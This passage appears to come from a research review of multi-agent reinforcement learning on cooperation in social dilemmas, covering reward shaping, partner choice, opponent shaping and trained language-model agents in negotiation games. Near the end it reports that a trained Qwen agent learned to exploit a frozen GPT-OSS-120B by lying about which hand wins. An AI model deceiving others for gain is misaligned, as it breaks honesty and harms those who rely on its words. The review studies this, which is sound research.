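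That correction is fragile. When the agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, as in the original games, the estimates of future prospects became misleading and cooperation under inequity aversion collapsed. Adding the same estimates to agents that knew the true rewards also ruined their cooperation. A version that left the reward unchanged and gave actions credit for the others' estimated gains still worked. In a Harvest-type game, agents with access to true rewards still produced the most apples, but nearly all of the extra apples went to one agent.

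The method also worked when two of the five agents valued apples at 2 points and the others at 1. Agents misjudged how much an apple was worth to some of their peers, but the groups still divided returns more evenly than groups using true rewards. The method still needs the other agents' observations and actions during training, which rival manufacturers might be just as reluctant to share.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) trains a helper to maximise the choices open to another agent whose goals the helper doesn't know. In three environments, helpers trained this way matched and sometimes outperformed those trained with more direct supervision. But the helper's only task was to help, so the experiments didn't test how it would weigh another agent's interests against its own.

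### Cooperation among training partners

The most serious objection is that none of these experiments tests agents with newcomers. Hughes and colleagues train and measure groups of five. Wei and colleagues use pairs, and Mohamed and colleagues use the same agents in every episode of their main experiments. McKee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use larger populations, so players meet in new combinations, but every player comes from the training population.

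Problems can appear even when agents are regrouped with familiar partners. McKee and colleagues note that in uniform populations, some agents take on the prosocial work and keep doing it however much their group changes. An agent that always cleans is useful if nobody else does, but it wastes its time in a group full of cleaners, and a group of free-riders can exploit it indefinitely.

Prosocial rewards differ in how exploitable they leave an agent. Under full sharing, an agent's reward rises when a partner eats, even if the partner never contributes. Its training partners have the same reward, so it never practices with a selfish one. The guilt penalty, by contrast, stops once the agent falls behind, so an agent that can see the reward traces could learn to stop cleaning at that point. Yet the guilty agents that Hughes and colleagues trained were still exploitable. Envy offers some protection,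 but in training it works because agents learn from being fined. A newcomer with a fixed policy can't learn from a fine, so unless it already backs off when fined, the fine only destroys points.

The best reason to expect more is the behaviour McKee and colleagues recorded in their successful mixed populations. Agents with higher SVO targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, kept a greater distance from others while harvesting, and went to clean the river while there were still apples to eat. These habits don't depend on an arrangement with a particular partner. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), found that varied social preferences produce varied policies, which might give agents practice with a wider range of partners. But it described the mechanisms that would extend cooperation to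 new partners as under-explored.

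## The case for selfish rewards in a well-chosen world and population

A selfish learner repeats whatever has earned it reward. In Cleanup, Harvest and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that has mostly been defection. Besides changing the reward formula, a designer can change the rules of the world or the co-players an agent meets in training, so that cooperating earns the agent more.

There are two reasons to prefer selfish rewards to prosocial ones. First, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) point out in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* that nobody may be able to impose a cooperative reward on every agent in a decentralised system. Second, a newcomer may defect, and Baker (2020) argues in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* that agents trained only among cooperators never encounter defection,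 so their training doesn't determine how they will respond to it. An agent that has had to look after its own interests among varied co-players has at least practised telling them apart.

### Features of the world that change what pays

A selfish agent can benefit from cooperating only if others respond to it later, so agents must at least meet repeatedly, but that is not enough for agents that learn from scratch. In Baker's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, and there is a 90% chance of another round. The grim-trigger threshold for these payoffs is a 50% chance, so cooperation is easily sustainable in principle, yet two selfish learners ended up defecting in every round. Baker notes that a learner does cooperate when its partner already plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

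With more than two players, an agent also needs to know who did what. Baker gave each of three players a random label of 16 numbers that all three could see. In each round, two played while the third watched. Selfish agents learned no reciprocity here either. They could tell each other apart, which makes reputations possible, but that alone doesn't give an agent a reason to care about reputation.

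Choice of partner does provide such a reason. In the experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, every agent picks a partner at the start of each round, having seen only what each of the others did last. The chosen agent cannot refuse. The pair then plays one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and these payoffs are the only rewards. Averaged over 14 runs, the agents went through four phases:

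- At first they chose partners indiscriminately. A good record brought no extra rounds, so nearly everyone learned to defect.
- After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. Being picked more often gave cooperators more rounds to play, and some of those rounds went well.
- After about 5,000 episodes, exploitation fell sharply, because agents had learned to defect against partners whose last action was a defection.
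- Mutual cooperation rose from about episode 7,500 and was the usual outcome after about 15,000. Most agents were then playing something close to tit-for-tat.

With random matching, the same learners quickly settled on defection and stayed there. The recovery under partner choice also depended on agents sometimes acting at random, which they did 5% of the time in the dilemma and 10% of the time when choosing partners. More randomness made the phases start sooner but left less cooperation at the end, while less randomness held back the move to cooperation.

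The learned rule depends on a partner's record rather than its identity, so it could in principle apply to any newcomer with a visible record. But the record contains only one action, so an agent that has just defected to punish an exploiter looks the same as one that defected on a cooperator. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) uses a richer setting, in which agents choose partners by reputation for ten rounds at a time and must learn which reputations signal a valuable partner.

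Sanctions are another way to make defection less rewarding. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, gave selfish agents in a Harvest-type game a beam that removes its target from play for 25 steps. The target misses its chance to eat but isn't fined, and the sender loses time chasing and aiming. At their low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random, and the orchard recovered only once they had learned to use the beam on each other. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

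The beam therefore helped to preserve the orchard by removing rivals rather than punishing greed. Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to compare policies that used the beam with policies that didn't, and found that the beam had created a second social dilemma. Late in training, an individual did better by using it whatever the others did, but the group did best when seven agents refrained.

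Defensible territory works on a similar principle. An agent with a patch to itself suffers the whole loss if it strips the patch, and a lone agent in this game learned to harvest almost optimally. Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents on a map and let only one of them use the beam. That agent took over a small area, kept the others out and harvested the area sustainably. It earned more than the other eleven, which exhausted most of the remaining map.

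When all the agents could use the beam, the layout of the walls determined how unequal their rewards were. On maps with single-entrance rooms, the first agent to learn to guard a room could take most of the reward for a long time. If one room was also more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. Adding entrances or removing the walls eliminated this early advantage. Defending territory can preserve an orchard, but it doesn't help a newcomer because it works by keeping other players away from the apples.

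### A population of learners and fixed strategies

All these features change the game. A designer who must send an agent into a world with fixed rules can still choose its training partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show how much that choice can affect cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each game lasts 100 rounds. Perfectly rational players who knew which round was last would defect throughout, but Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

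A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (both cooperated, only it did, only the other player did, or neither did). All five are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the pool includes generous players, near-constant defectors, rough versions of tit-for-tat and many strategies that make little sense.

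The agent receives no label identifying the kind of co-player it faces. It can only infer this from the history of the current game, which it processes with a recurrent neural network, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. A2C, a standard one, makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. The other, which they introduce as Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict how a game will unfold, including the agent's own actions. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the total reward Q that would follow each action. It then shifts its predicted behaviour p towards the better action:

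π(action) ∝ p(action) × exp(βQ(action)).

The PPI network first trains on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. With β = 0.01, an action that looks 10 points better has its odds multiplied by only about 1.1. But the network then retrains on games played with the shifted policy, and this cycle repeats 30 times, so small shifts can add up.

The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. Weis and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, each with a different random seed. No agent had a prosocial reward, and neither algorithm included a model of how the other agents learn.

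### From inference to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain this result as a chain of events, and they tested the main links separately.

The chain begins with the fixed strategies, which give an agent a reason to find out whom it is playing. Suppose a partner responds only to the agent's last move. The agent gives up 1 point by cooperating now and gains 2 points if the partner cooperates in the next round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the partner's cooperation more than 50 percentage points more likely. It is worthwhile with a partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 10% after defection, but not with one that always cooperates or always defects. If both probabilities are drawn at random, it is worthwhile with only one partner in eight. An agent that always cooperates or always defects will therefore do badly against some of the pool.

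To check that agents learn to make this distinction, Weis and colleagues trained a PPI agent against only fixed strategies. By the end of training, it could identify a partner's strategy during a game and move towards the best response to it. This is in-context learning, because the network's weights do not change during a game and the agent adapts using only the history it has seen.

Such an agent's adaptability also makes it vulnerable to extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain. A simple extorter in this game might cooperate 70% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner always defects, it soon gets 0 per round. If the partner always cooperates, it gets 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 on average, while the extorter gets 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. Cooperating is still the partner's best reply,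 so an agent that looks for the best reply will accept the smaller share.

Weis and colleagues froze their adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. With PPI, the extorter got about 0.9 points per round, slightly less than the 1 point each agent gets from mutual cooperation, but more than its partner got. With A2C, an extorter got about 1.25 against an adaptive agent also trained with A2C. Two defectors get 0, so a learner that meets an adaptive partner has a selfish reason to abandon constant defection.

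When two extorters meet, each offers some cooperation, but only in return for cooperation. In the example above, the partner's response is strong enough that each player gains by cooperating more often. When Weis and colleagues trained two PPI extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards more cooperation within games, and learning across games then reinforced the change.

In the full population, all of this happens at once. The fixed strategies keep the learners adaptable, their adaptability makes extortion profitable, and their attempts to extort each other lead to cooperation. Weis and colleagues saw these stages within single games partway through training. Learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and then cooperated more. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

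The third link is less secure with A2C. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five seeds they later fell back to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. This happened in the isolated test of two extorters, not in the mixed population.

### Two changes that bring defection back

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered.

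One test removed the fixed strategies from the population, so that learners met only other learners. Both algorithms ended in mutual defection. For PPI, the test also replaced the initial training games with random sequences of actions. The A2C version changed only the population, so it gives cleaner evidence that the fixed strategies are necessary for cooperation.

In the other test, they kept the fixed strategies but told the agent at the start of each game either the probabilities that define its co-player's fixed strategy or that its co-player was another learner. Again, both algorithms ended in mutual defection. An agent with this information can use one rule for fixed strategies and a separate rule for learners. It develops the second rule only in games between learners, as it would in ordinary self-play.

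This does not necessarily conflict with the idea that recognisable identities help cooperation. Baker's random labels only let agents tell players apart, so agents still had to discover how each player behaved, whereas the labels that Weis and colleagues added gave them that information.

The ablations also bear on newcomers, because an agent without labels must practise inferring a strategy from behaviour, as it would need to do with a stranger. This skill doesn't make the agent kind. The best response to a newcomer that always cooperates is to defect, and the training rewards defection in that case. The reported cooperation is between learners from the same population, and whether cooperation that arises from extortion amounts to a cooperative disposition is a separate question.

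### Random social preferences

Drawing five probabilities at random is easy, but few games have strategies that are this simple to list. Baker's method produces varied co-players without such a list by randomising what the agents are rewarded for, which leads them to behave differently.

The method, called randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP), divides the players into random groups in each training episode. Each player's reward becomes a randomly weighted average of its own payoff and those of its group members. A player may be entirely selfish in one episode and put more weight on its partner's payoff than on its own in the next. Players see these weights only with random noise added, and the amount of noise differs from player to player. A player that can't tell from the noisy weights whether another player is a friend has to watch what that player does.

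RUSP is a hybrid, because most of its training rewards are prosocial. But training also covers the original game, with selfish rewards and no noise, and the agents can be tested there, unlike in designs that give an agent one fixed level of concern for others.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way cooperated with their own copies in the selfish test. Baker also paired them with a strategy that always cooperates and one that always defects. The agents defected more against the defector, which is evidence of reciprocity towards co-players outside the training population. More noise during training made reciprocity appear sooner. When group members shared rewards equally and knew it for certain, reciprocity never appeared.

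The players also need to know different things. When Baker gave both players the same noisy information, they learned to defect. When their information differed but was equally noisy, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity was strongest when the amount of noise also differed between players. Giving each player a 10% chance of being replaced by a past version of the policy made the result much more stable.

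With the same training, agents learned to use the identity labels in the three-player game. Baker had an agent watch a co-player that always cooperated or always defected, and let the agent play only in the final round. The agent then usually treated the co-player the way the co-player had treated others. In a harder test, Baker checked whether an agent could cooperate with one familiar partner while defecting against a known defector. In some runs, agents cooperated up to 60% more with the good partner, but this required frequent play against past policies and was far from perfect.

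Baker also tested games in which cooperation means forming a team. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode, even though a third player could tempt either partner away.

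In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents can attack each other and there is only enough food for two. With random preferences and enough noise, two agents learned to team up, and in some cases one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths. Baker presents this as early evidence of team formation. It also shows that learning to cooperate with one agent can mean learning to exclude another. Teams fixed in advance still did better, and training was slow, with 1,000 rounds of learning taking about 3.8 million episodes.

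In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's agents reached total rewards comparable to earlier methods. Uncertainty made little difference there, and randomly prosocial rewards were enough. So while Baker's method extends beyond matrix games, these results don't show that agents had to read each other's intentions to cooperate.

### How much variety helps, and what kind

If varied partners help, a designer might train a larger population. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four games: HarvestPatch, which has mixed motives; Traffic Navigation, which requires coordination; Overcooked, in which two cooks share a reward; and Capture the Flag, a contest between teams.

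They trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents, plus sixteen in Capture the Flag. To measure variety, they estimated how likely two agents drawn from the population were to choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in every game, but the benefit depended on the game:

| Game | Effect of a larger population on performance |
|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | None detected (p = 1.0) |
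| Traffic Navigation | None detected (p = 1.0) |
| Overcooked | Better, with most of the gain from one agent to two |
| Capture the Flag | Better, with skill ratings rising from 751 to 1,145 |

The null result in HarvestPatch matters most here because HarvestPatch is the only social dilemma of the four. It is compatible with Weis and colleagues' result because the two studies vary different things. The agents in a larger HarvestPatch population differ because they start from different random weights and explore differently. They all learn from the same selfish reward, and they may act differently but still overharvest the patch. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can lead to the same outcome, so their measure doesn't necessarily capture differences in strategy. The fixed strategies in Weis and colleagues' mixed pool differ in how they respond to cooperation, which determines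 whether an agent gains by cooperating with them.

McKee and colleagues also varied the number of training maps, from 1 to 10,000. With more training maps, agents did better on maps they had never seen, and the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar maps almost disappeared at around 1,000 training maps. The benefits were less clear when agents from different populations met. In HarvestPatch, one agent from one population joined five from another. Agents trained on a single map did best when they joined a group trained on 10,000 maps, and agents trained on 10,000 maps did worst when they joined a group trained on few. Broad training may have made agents more restrained and therefore easier to exploit, but rewards alone aren't enough evidence to confirm this.

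In games where everyone has the same goal, training on varied maps can also prepare an agent for new partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play, so each agent had only one kind of partner, but changed the environment from episode to episode.

A small game shows why this might work. Two players must step onto two different green squares. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can settle on a convention such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. When the squares and starting positions change in every episode, such a convention is useless, and the players have to respond to where everyone is. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a map they had never trained on, compared with 0.955 for a player that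 responds perfectly.

Jha and colleagues then built a generator for Overcooked kitchens and trained agents with every method for 3 billion steps. On average across five standard kitchens, agents trained in generated kitchens worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained in the standard kitchens, including ones trained with a varied set of partners. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained with the two main single-kitchen methods scored zero.

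Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people to play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. Agents trained in varied kitchens scored higher with people than agents trained by single-kitchen self-play or with a varied set of partners. They scored lower than agents trained in those two kitchens with E3T, a leading method, but people rated them more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable than any of the alternatives. They also bumped into their human partners least often, which the researchers take as a sign that they had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way.

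These games are purely cooperative, because both players receive the same reward. A newcomer may be clumsy or follow another convention, but it has nothing to gain from the agent's loss. The experiments are evidence that training in varied environments helps agents coordinate with strangers. They can't show that it would make a selfish agent hold back, because a selfish agent trained on thousands of orchards may just get better at emptying unfamiliar ones.

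### Beyond two players and two moves

The mixed-pool result comes from a two-player matrix game, which is the obvious objection to it. Three features of that game make the mechanism easier to establish than it would be in Cleanup or Harvest.

In a repeated game with two players and two actions, five numbers describe any strategy that looks back one round, so random draws are bound to include some strategies that reward cooperation. Strategies in a grid game can't be described with so few numbers. A network with random weights will mostly wander, and agents trained on selfish rewards may all defect. Researchers would have to build or train co-players that respond to cooperation in different ways, and Baker's random preferences are one way to do this.

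Second, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma see each other's choices after every round. In Cleanup, an agent with a limited view may not see who is cleaning, and in Harvest, a few eaten apples are weak evidence of greed. So an agent would need much longer to infer a co-player's strategy, and an extorter much longer to influence it.

The third difference is the number of players. In a two-player game, an agent that withholds cooperation hurts only the player that defected. If an agent in a five-player Harvest responds to one greedy neighbour by overharvesting, it also hurts the three that showed restraint. A beam would let the agent target only the offender, but the selfish agents that Perolat and colleagues trained used their beams to remove competitors.

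Weis and colleagues reply that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots, already adapt to what they see in context and have trained on a wide variety of behaviour. They therefore expect ordinary training with diverse co-players to scale. This prediction is reasonable, but their own experiments use a much smaller system, a recurrent network with a 128-number internal state.

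The language models in *OpenSocialJax* illustrate the first half of the chain. Claude did a growing share of the cleaning in the mixed group, which shows how an agent that adapts to its partners can end up doing their share of the work. The second half requires agents to keep learning from such encounters until they resist exploitation. The experiment did not train the models on the games, so it could not show whether the free-riders and the cleaner would have ended up sharing the work.

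## The case for changing the learning rule

A well-chosen environment or population can make cooperation beneficial to an agent, but the agent still has to discover this. Its co-players are learning too, and what they learn depends on how it treats them. Most of the agents described so far ignore this and learn as if their co-players' behavior were fixed, so they can miss a cooperative outcome that would benefit everyone.

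### What an ordinary learner leaves out

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, demonstrated the problem in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players lost 1 point if they both cooperated and 2 if they both defected, while a lone defector lost nothing and a lone cooperator lost 3. The discount factor was 0.96, far above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 for these payoffs. The agents had access to the exact effect of every small policy change on their return, so they didn't have to learn from noisy samples. Pairs of ordinary learners still averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost permanent defection.

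Because untrained co-players don't yet reward cooperation or punish defection, an agent that cooperates loses a point and gets nothing in return. Each learning step therefore makes both players more likely to defect, until both always do.

Making cooperation more valuable doesn't change the direction of that step, because the benefit of cooperating goes to the partner, and the agent gets some of it back only if the partner responds. The best argument against relying on environment design alone is that increasing the value of cooperation gives ordinary learners no incentive to start cooperating unless the population already contains partners that respond.

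Ordinary learning doesn't always end in defection, however. Q-learners keep a running estimate of the value of each action. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that under certain conditions, a Q-learner playing itself can move from constant defection to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. The paper also cites experiments without self-play in which players still cooperated most of the time. But the proof covers only self-play under those conditions, so a designer can't count on ordinary learners to cooperate.

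### Learning that anticipates learning

In opponent shaping, an agent's learning takes into account how its actions change what its co-players learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness", with an algorithm called LOLA. By convention, "opponent" includes partners in mixed-motive games.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step that it expects its co-player to take next. For small steps, the LOLA update is approximately

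change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to the agent's policy and the co-player's policy. The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how the co-player's policy affects the agent's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction of the co-player's learning. Their product favours policies that lead the co-player to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

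Suppose an agent becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates. The agent may not benefit immediately, but its partner now earns more by cooperating, so the partner's next learning step moves towards cooperation. LOLA's update includes the agent's gain from that shift, which the ordinary update leaves out.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the score for full cooperation. Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of these pairs' outcomes as tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. When agents had to estimate everything from sampled games, LOLA's tit-for-tat share fell to 66.4% and its average score to −1.17 per round.

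A selfish player also has a reason to adopt LOLA, because it earned more against both ordinary learners and other LOLA agents. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent earned −1.28 and another ordinary learner earned −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent earned −1.04 and an ordinary learner earned −1.54. There was therefore no dilemma about who should adopt LOLA first, whereas reward sharing can create one. A more elaborate version that anticipated LOLA's own learning gained nothing against it, though Foerster and colleagues warn that a method that searches more widely might be able to exploit LOLA.

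LOLA has three practical problems. First, it needs the co-player's policy parameters, or a model of them fitted to the co-player's observed moves. In the Coin Game, an agent gains a point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Around 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, compared with around 60% when they used a fitted model.

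Second, LOLA assumes that its co-player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. Third, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) considers this impractical for language models, which have billions of parameters.

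### Advantage Alignment, term by term

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that gets a similar effect with less computation. The method uses advantages, which most modern reinforcement-learning algorithms already calculate. An action's advantage is the return that follows it minus the return the agent expected in that situation. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

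The method assumes that each co-player wants to maximise its own return and is more likely to take actions that promise it more. An agent can then influence a co-player's choices by changing what those choices lead to. If a co-player did something at round k that helped the agent, the agent wants that choice to turn out well for the co-player, so it should help the co-player in later rounds. If the choice hurt the agent, it should do the opposite. Duque and colleagues derive this from the formula for the agent's expected return, and the result is an ordinary update with a modified advantage:

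A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t), where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k < t.

- A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in the current round. Without the rest of the formula, this is ordinary selfish learning.
- The sum in brackets is a record of how well earlier rounds went for the agent, compared with what it expected. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight. A partner's unexpected cooperation raises this sum, and unexpected defection lowers it.
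- A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage in the current round, which shows whether the outcome was better or worse for the co-player than expected.
- β sets the strength of the added term. In theory, it measures how closely a co-player's choices follow its expected returns. In practice, researchers tune it.

The added term is the product of the record and the co-player's advantage, so its effect depends on both signs:

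| | Outcome is good for the co-player | Outcome is bad for the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier rounds went well for the agent** | Action becomes more likely | Action becomes less likely |
| **Earlier rounds went badly for the agent** | Action becomes less likely | Action becomes more likely |

Suppose that cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. A selfish learner would learn to cooperate less. If the agent's advantage was 1 in the last round and 0.5 in the round before, the record is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.305. The modified advantage is then −1 + 0.9 × 1.305 × 2, or about 1.35, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the advantages in those rounds had been −1 and −0.5 instead, the modified advantage would be about −3.35, and the agent would learn to withdraw cooperation faster than a selfish learner.

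The formula therefore builds reciprocity into learning, though the agent still tries to maximise its own return. Duque and colleagues found that their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also proved that, under a technical condition on the policies, LOLA's update contains the same kind of product of advantages.

They also prove that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. This keeps the method from disrupting stable cooperation. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term can't move the players away from it once both have fully settled there.

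*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, which adds one product for each co-player. Every product uses the same record of the agent's past advantages, because the record doesn't include who caused them. If one greedy neighbour in Harvest makes recent rounds go badly, the added term pushes the agent to act against the restrained neighbours too. Duque and colleagues applied their method to a seven-player harvest game, where it outscored the other algorithms they compared, so this flaw doesn't necessarily stop the method from working in larger groups.

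### Three games for language models

Unlike the small networks in these experiments, language models have already learned a great deal about human behaviour, including cooperation. Piche and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds, to test whether this knowledge prevents the usual shift towards defection.

The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The prompt doesn't name the game and labels the moves A and B, so a model can't simply repeat text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data.

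In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. At least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. The players simultaneously request a number of each item, and if together they request more of an item than there are, the game divides it in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to Alice and 1 each to Bob. If Bob leaves them all to Alice, she gets 100 points. If both ask for ten, they get five each, so Bob gains 5 points and Alice loses 50.

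Trust-and-Split has only one kind of item, ten coins, but it adds private information and messages between the two players. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie, and then both submit their requests for coins at the same time. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round, so a player can find out that its partner lied.

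The payoffs in Trust-and-Split strongly favour cooperation. Each player averages 50 points per round if both always leave the coins to the winning hand, and 27.5 if both always ask for all ten. A player with the losing hand loses 5 points by leaving the coins, and its partner gains 50. Making cooperation more valuable is unlikely to help if a selfish learner won't cooperate on these terms with a partner it will meet again.

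### How ordinary training made language models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play. They used a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, which scores each game by comparing it with others. In their version, the compared games start from the same random seed, so differences in results come from what the players did rather than from luck.

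Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them started with rewards above the level of mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before their scores collapsed. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy right away, so training never got them to cooperate successfully. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents usually told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

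A model's cooperative habits may also be fragile before any multi-agent training begins. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared released versions of seven model lineages: the original pretrained model, one trained on demonstrations, and one further trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each played social dilemmas for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last forty rounds rather than the last two, cooperation fell on average by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points in those trained on demonstrations, and 11 points in those further trained on preferences or rewards. These results show that the usual preparation of a language model can leave it less able to sustain cooperation over a long game. They can't explain the greedy drift, because Liu and colleagues didn't train the models to play each other.

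### Cooperation that survives a defector

Piche and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment. The agent played half its training games against its current version and half against earlier versions stored in a buffer, so that it wouldn't learn a strategy that worked only against its current version.

For comparison, they trained some ordinary GRPO agents on their own rewards, which produced defectors, and others on the sum of both players' rewards, which produced cooperators. The table shows average points per round when these agents played each other in Trust-and-Split.

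| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards cooperate almost perfectly with each other, but they keep cooperating when a partner takes advantage of them. An agent that truthfully left the coins to the winning hand, and asked for all ten when it held that hand, would average 25 against a player that always asked for everything. The trained cooperators averaged less than that. This confirms the earlier worry about agents that train only with prosocial partners.

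The Advantage Alignment agents fell short of that perfect cooperation, but they protected themselves against defectors. Against defectors they earned 26.2, slightly less than the 27.5 they could have earned by defecting throughout. The defectors earned 30.0, well below the 41.6 that Advantage Alignment agents earned with each other. In one recorded game, an agent asked for everything after its partner had been greedy, then returned to cooperating once its partner did.

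Split No-Comm produced a similar pattern. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 points with each other, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for two defectors. Against a defector, they earned 82.0 and the defector earned 86.5. A hand-written agent that always cooperated earned only 68.3 against a defector, which earned 141.7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators, and lost only the first round to a constant defector.

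The agents weren't generous to everyone. They earned 134 points to a hand-written cooperator's 102.7 in Split No-Comm, and they took more than half of the total when paired with the summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split. When a partner cooperates unconditionally, neither its behavior nor the learning rule gives a reciprocating agent a reason to hold back.

Prompting was a poor substitute for training. When Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it played a similar strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate robustly in either splitting game.

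### Learning against a frozen partner

A defector with a fixed policy is a fairly weak test because it doesn't learn to exploit its partner's particular weaknesses. Piche and colleagues therefore froze one player in Trust-and-Split and trained a new Qwen agent to earn as much as possible against it.

When the frozen player was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to lie about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a smaller commercial OpenAI model, exploitation began after about 150 steps.

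When the frozen player was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. It used the same selfish learning rule that had produced defectors in self-play, but this time its partner already rewarded cooperation and punished greed.

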